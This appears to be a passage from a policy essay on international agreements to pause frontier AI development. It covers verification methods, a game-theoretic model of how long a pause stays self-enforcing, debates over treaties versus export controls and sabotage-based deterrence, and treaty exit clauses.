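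| **Whistleblowers** | Any kind of violation | Ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| **Interviews with staff** | Any kind of violation | Ready | Staff may lie successfully |
| **National intelligence** | Any kind of violation | Already in use | Other governments cannot easily check the findings |

The methods that rely on people are the most readily available, and the biological convention shows that they can work, but slowly. A defector exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme in 1989, more than fourteen years after the treaty entered into force. A pause on AI would need much faster detection. The technical methods would be faster, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until research has advanced substantially.

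Estimates of how long this research would take are fairly optimistic. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of tamper-proof monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The prospects it describes for small devices such as AI-guided weapons are much worse. An agreement in 2029 therefore looks technically possible, but governments would have to pay for the tools before they had agreed to use them.

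Better algorithms are harder to inspect than chips. Plan A requires companies to make their research transparent, so a hidden project could read about any new method as soon as somebody discovered it. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that a sufficiently efficient method would defeat any regime that relies on large data centres, and proposed restricting the publication of AI research. Other readers replied that Plan A does try to slow such progress. Under the first reader's alternative, American and Chinese officials would watch each other's laboratories, so both governments would learn of the efficient method and either could use it in secret.

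### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Even good inspectors need time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause between two rival powers, estimates how much they would have. A leader is six months ahead of a follower, which advances both by its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader stops while the follower continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because the less there is left to copy, the less copying helps. In a simplified version of the model, the catch-up time is

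*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*,

where *G* is the gap between the two, *δ* is the share of it that the follower closes each month by copying, and *a* is the speed of its own research.

Suppose both countries pause but keep buying chips, which they need to serve customers. Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A secret programme that starts in month 24 therefore begins with four times the research capacity of one that starts at once, while the leader's best model has not improved. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it started after a year and 5.74 months if it started after two. The catch-up time shrinks even if neither side cheats in the meantime, and the visible gap between them stays the same.

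Monitoring is more expensive when inspectors have less time to catch a violation. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each government, an open race is worth 1, and a breakout that the rival does not answer in time is worth 3.2. A cheater stands to gain 0.7, or to lose 1.5 if inspectors catch the violation in time. By the earlier condition for cheating, inspectors must have at least a 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32 per cent, chance of catching it in time. If they would discover a violation *m* times a month on average and have *w* months, their chance is 1 − *e*⁻ᵐʷ, which reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is 0.383.

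Monitoring costs each government 27*m*, and restraint is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27 = 0.0556. At that rate inspectors need 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, and from then on the governments can no longer sustain a voluntary agreement. By month 24 adequate monitoring would cost each government 1.8, which is more than the 1.5 it gains from restraint, so both would rather race.

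Changes to the assumptions move the date a good deal.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it** | 25.5 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never |
| **The leader needs two months to restart** | 10.9 |
| **Compute doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
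| **The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing** | Never |

Matched safety research makes restraint less dangerous, which raises the value of the agreement and makes breaking it less tempting. With monitoring at half price, cooperation does not fail at month 31.8, because by then the follower can no longer catch up before Gan's 36-month pause ends, and the calculation no longer applies.

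These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values each country places on survival and control, and takes the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The pause is shorter than Plan A's 60 months, and begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers, not the best scientists. When Gan used the scenario's estimate that an unrestrained race has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, cooperation could be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In the first months the leader would fear a race too much to restart, so its threat to do so would deter no one.

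Two assumptions probably make the model too optimistic. A 32 per cent chance of detection deters a cheater who compares average payoffs, but it lets two breakouts in three succeed. Governments that feared a decisive defeat, as Mearsheimer expects, would want better odds. Limiting a breakout's chance of success to 10 per cent would cost each side about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times the 1.5 that each gains by choosing restraint over a race. The monitoring cost also covers only resources, not the security risk of being inspected. If fear of exposure had the same effect as doubling that cost, there would be no agreement.

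Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. Its cheater runs a normal research programme in secret, whereas Plan A's inspectors would leave the cheater only 1.5 per cent of its chips. With that share, the simplified formula gives the follower a catch-up time at the start of about 26 months instead of 12. The model also treats the moment the follower passes the frozen leader as decisive, although the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses the best scientists. The warning time would shrink more slowly if the two countries also limited their chips, but Plan A does not limit them because it relies on growing compute to produce the economic benefits that make a pause attractive.

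Gan's figures are also relevant to Kokotajlo's proposal that the United States go first. A leader that stopped on its own would have about 12 months before China overtook it. If it only slowed down, it could keep its lead for longer by putting a little under 1 per cent of its compute into improving its models. The United States could therefore go first for a trial period without being overtaken, but Beijing could wait for that period to end.

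### Stag Hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Gan's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue instead that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, or Stag Hunt, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to winning alone. Advocates of an American race already believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act as defensive realists. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on these premises, a race is self-defeating.

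If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces, the rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A technology can give its first owner such an advantage only if it improves very fast, which is also when engineers are most likely to lose control of it. If the United States succeeded, the few people in charge of the project would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and the country might lose its democracy.

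Katzke and Futerman assign a payoff of 10 to mutual restraint and 1 to a mutual race. Their text implies values of 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for one left behind, though their printed table seems to reverse these two. If *r* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*r* and racing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*). Restraint is better whenever *r* is above one-ninth, so even weak inspections could give a state enough confidence to hold back.

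The conclusion depends almost entirely on valuing racing alone at 2. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be at least 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. At 12, the state would race whatever its rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state does race. The United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Racing is then the smaller risk. A treaty would reverse the choice if it brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent.

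The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is that officials may not share their estimate of the dangers. A government confident that it could control the system and protect its data centres would value winning about as much as restraint, or more. Katzke and Futerman can answer that this confidence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case for racing, since a system powerful enough to overwhelm every army would be very dangerous to mishandle. Their argument is strong against anyone who accepts its premises, but an offensive realist would not accept them, because a state that wants hegemony may take considerable risks to get it.

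Katzke and Futerman think arms control could work for a superintelligence project, though they do not claim it can work for AI in general, whose military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. A superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, and nothing else in the economy would depend on it until it succeeded. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, it would be easy to recognise and poorly integrated into the economy, which is the best combination for a treaty. That seems too optimistic, because commercial AI companies use the same data centres to train the models they sell. Katzke and Futerman also concede in a footnote that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites would make control harder.

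### The case against a treaty

Four days after Plan A's release, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argued the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that the United States would obey a treaty because its courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its companies did not. China is also behind in models and chips, so a rule that slowed everyone would favour it even if nobody cheated. They conclude that Beijing will join only an agreement that gives it an advantage.

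They also think verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack, and an inventory would not show the difference. (They say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this point and that they edited it.) They argue that arms control was built to count and cap weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, energy and talent. They want the United States and its allies to deny those inputs to China and to move as fast as possible themselves.

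The Soviet biological weapons programme supports their view better than the examples they choose. They rely more on Germany, which broke the Treaty of Versailles in the 1920s and 1930s. But they acknowledge that the other powers knew about those violations and lacked the will to respond, which suggests that the treaty failed because violations went unpunished, not because they went undetected. In Plan A the punishment is a return to the race, which the victim can begin without anyone else's approval. But a government that had let its AI industry slow down for years might hesitate to do so.

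Denying China advanced chips works only if the United States can find out where the chips go, and a government that can do that has much of what it needs to verify a cap. Dodge and Hochberg argue that a treaty could not be enforced, citing smuggling through Singapore and Chinese use of foreign cloud services, but the same leaks weaken the export controls they favour. An agreement would at least give American inspectors access to Chinese data centres, which no export rule does.

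Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that American control of these inputs will lose half its strength in five to ten years. Plan A's agreement would run from 2029 to 2040, so it would cover the years in which denial stopped working. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that a lead of a few years is enough if it is decisive. But then losing the race would be as dangerous as Katzke and Futerman say, and China would have a strong motive to stop the race by other means.

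### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would make use of that motive. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Hendrycks's organisation, argues that a state that built superintelligence would either keep control of it and threaten its rivals, or lose control and threaten everyone. The rivals lose in both cases, so they would have reason to interfere, for example by cyberattack, and the threat alone might be enough to deter the state.

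Deterrence appeals to realists because it needs no treaty, inspectors or trust, and is cheaper for the rivals than matching the project. But a threat to sabotage is credible only if carrying it out is better than doing nothing. Suppose that losing the race would do a state 100 units of harm and war would do it 1,000. If the rival's project is certain to succeed, sabotage is worthwhile if it carries less than a 10 per cent risk of war. If the project has a 30 per cent chance of success, the acceptable risk falls to 3 per cent. The state therefore needs good information about how close its rival is to success, which inspectors would provide.

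A few months earlier, Katzke and Futerman had described such attacks as one of the main dangers of a race. They warned that a state might wrongly believe it could limit a strike on data centres or chip factories. They also pointed out that a project open enough for rivals to monitor is also open to theft, while securing it against theft makes an attack more likely. They see preventive sabotage as a way for a war to start, and the prospect of it as a reason to sign a treaty.

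In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics of the scheme that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent one. They argued that states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful work is to find measures that make those threats stabilising. This is a good reply to those who call the proposal reckless, but a weaker one to those who prefer a treaty, because the measures most likely to stabilise the threats, such as agreed definitions of a forbidden project and reliable information about the other side's data centres, would already make up most of a treaty.

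The two approaches may therefore work better together. If fear of sabotage lowered the value of an unanswered breakout in Gan's example from 3.2 to 2.8, the agreement would need about 3.3 months of warning instead of 6.89. That would extend cooperation as far as halving the cost of monitoring. The threat would also add the risk that a government might misread an inspector's report and attack a data centre that was complying with the agreement.

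### Leaving the agreement

Governments draft exit clauses before they know whether their partners will cheat, so the clauses are a good guide to what governments fear. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied the clauses in treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Biological Weapons Convention, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Washington naval treaty. None of these treaties lists conditions for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. The clauses mostly set out how one member can leave if the treaty has not achieved its purpose. Some treaties, like the NPT, require a departing member to explain which extraordinary events made it leave.

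Finke considers a treaty in which NATO's members and China cap training compute. Neither side could switch off the other's chips, and the main reason to comply would be reputation. After a fixed period, a new organisation would set the conditions for raising the cap. Any member could leave in extraordinary circumstances. Finke argues that giving members too little freedom makes violations more likely, because governments may change their minds about AI faster than about other subjects. A government that can leave the treaty has less reason to violate it secretly.

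The length of the notice period shows how much warning each side thinks it needs. Finke recommends four months, which is shorter than in nearly three-quarters of the 86 agreements in an earlier study, because a country outside the treaty might suddenly acquire enough chips to reach the cap, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The clause therefore protects mainly against outsiders and much less against a partner. A member that gives notice frees its rival to prepare, whereas a member that cheats in month 24 of Gan's pause may have nearly six months before it catches up with the leader. Any government that wanted a head start would skip the notice, so an exit clause can reduce cheating by governments that have grown worried, but not by those that planned to exploit the treaty.

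An end date limits what a cheater can gain. In Gan's model, a single pause of just under 12 months would be safe without inspectors, because the follower could not catch up before the leader restarted. Renewing the pause would bring back the danger, since a secret programme begun in the first pause could continue through the second. Finke warns that developers who expected the pause to end would also use the time to prepare for the restart. Two governments that expected undetected cheating should therefore agree only to a short pause and treat every renewal as a new decision. Plan A assumes that each side will hide chips, yet it proposes a five-year pause, so it depends on inspectors keeping the hidden share close to 1.5 per cent.
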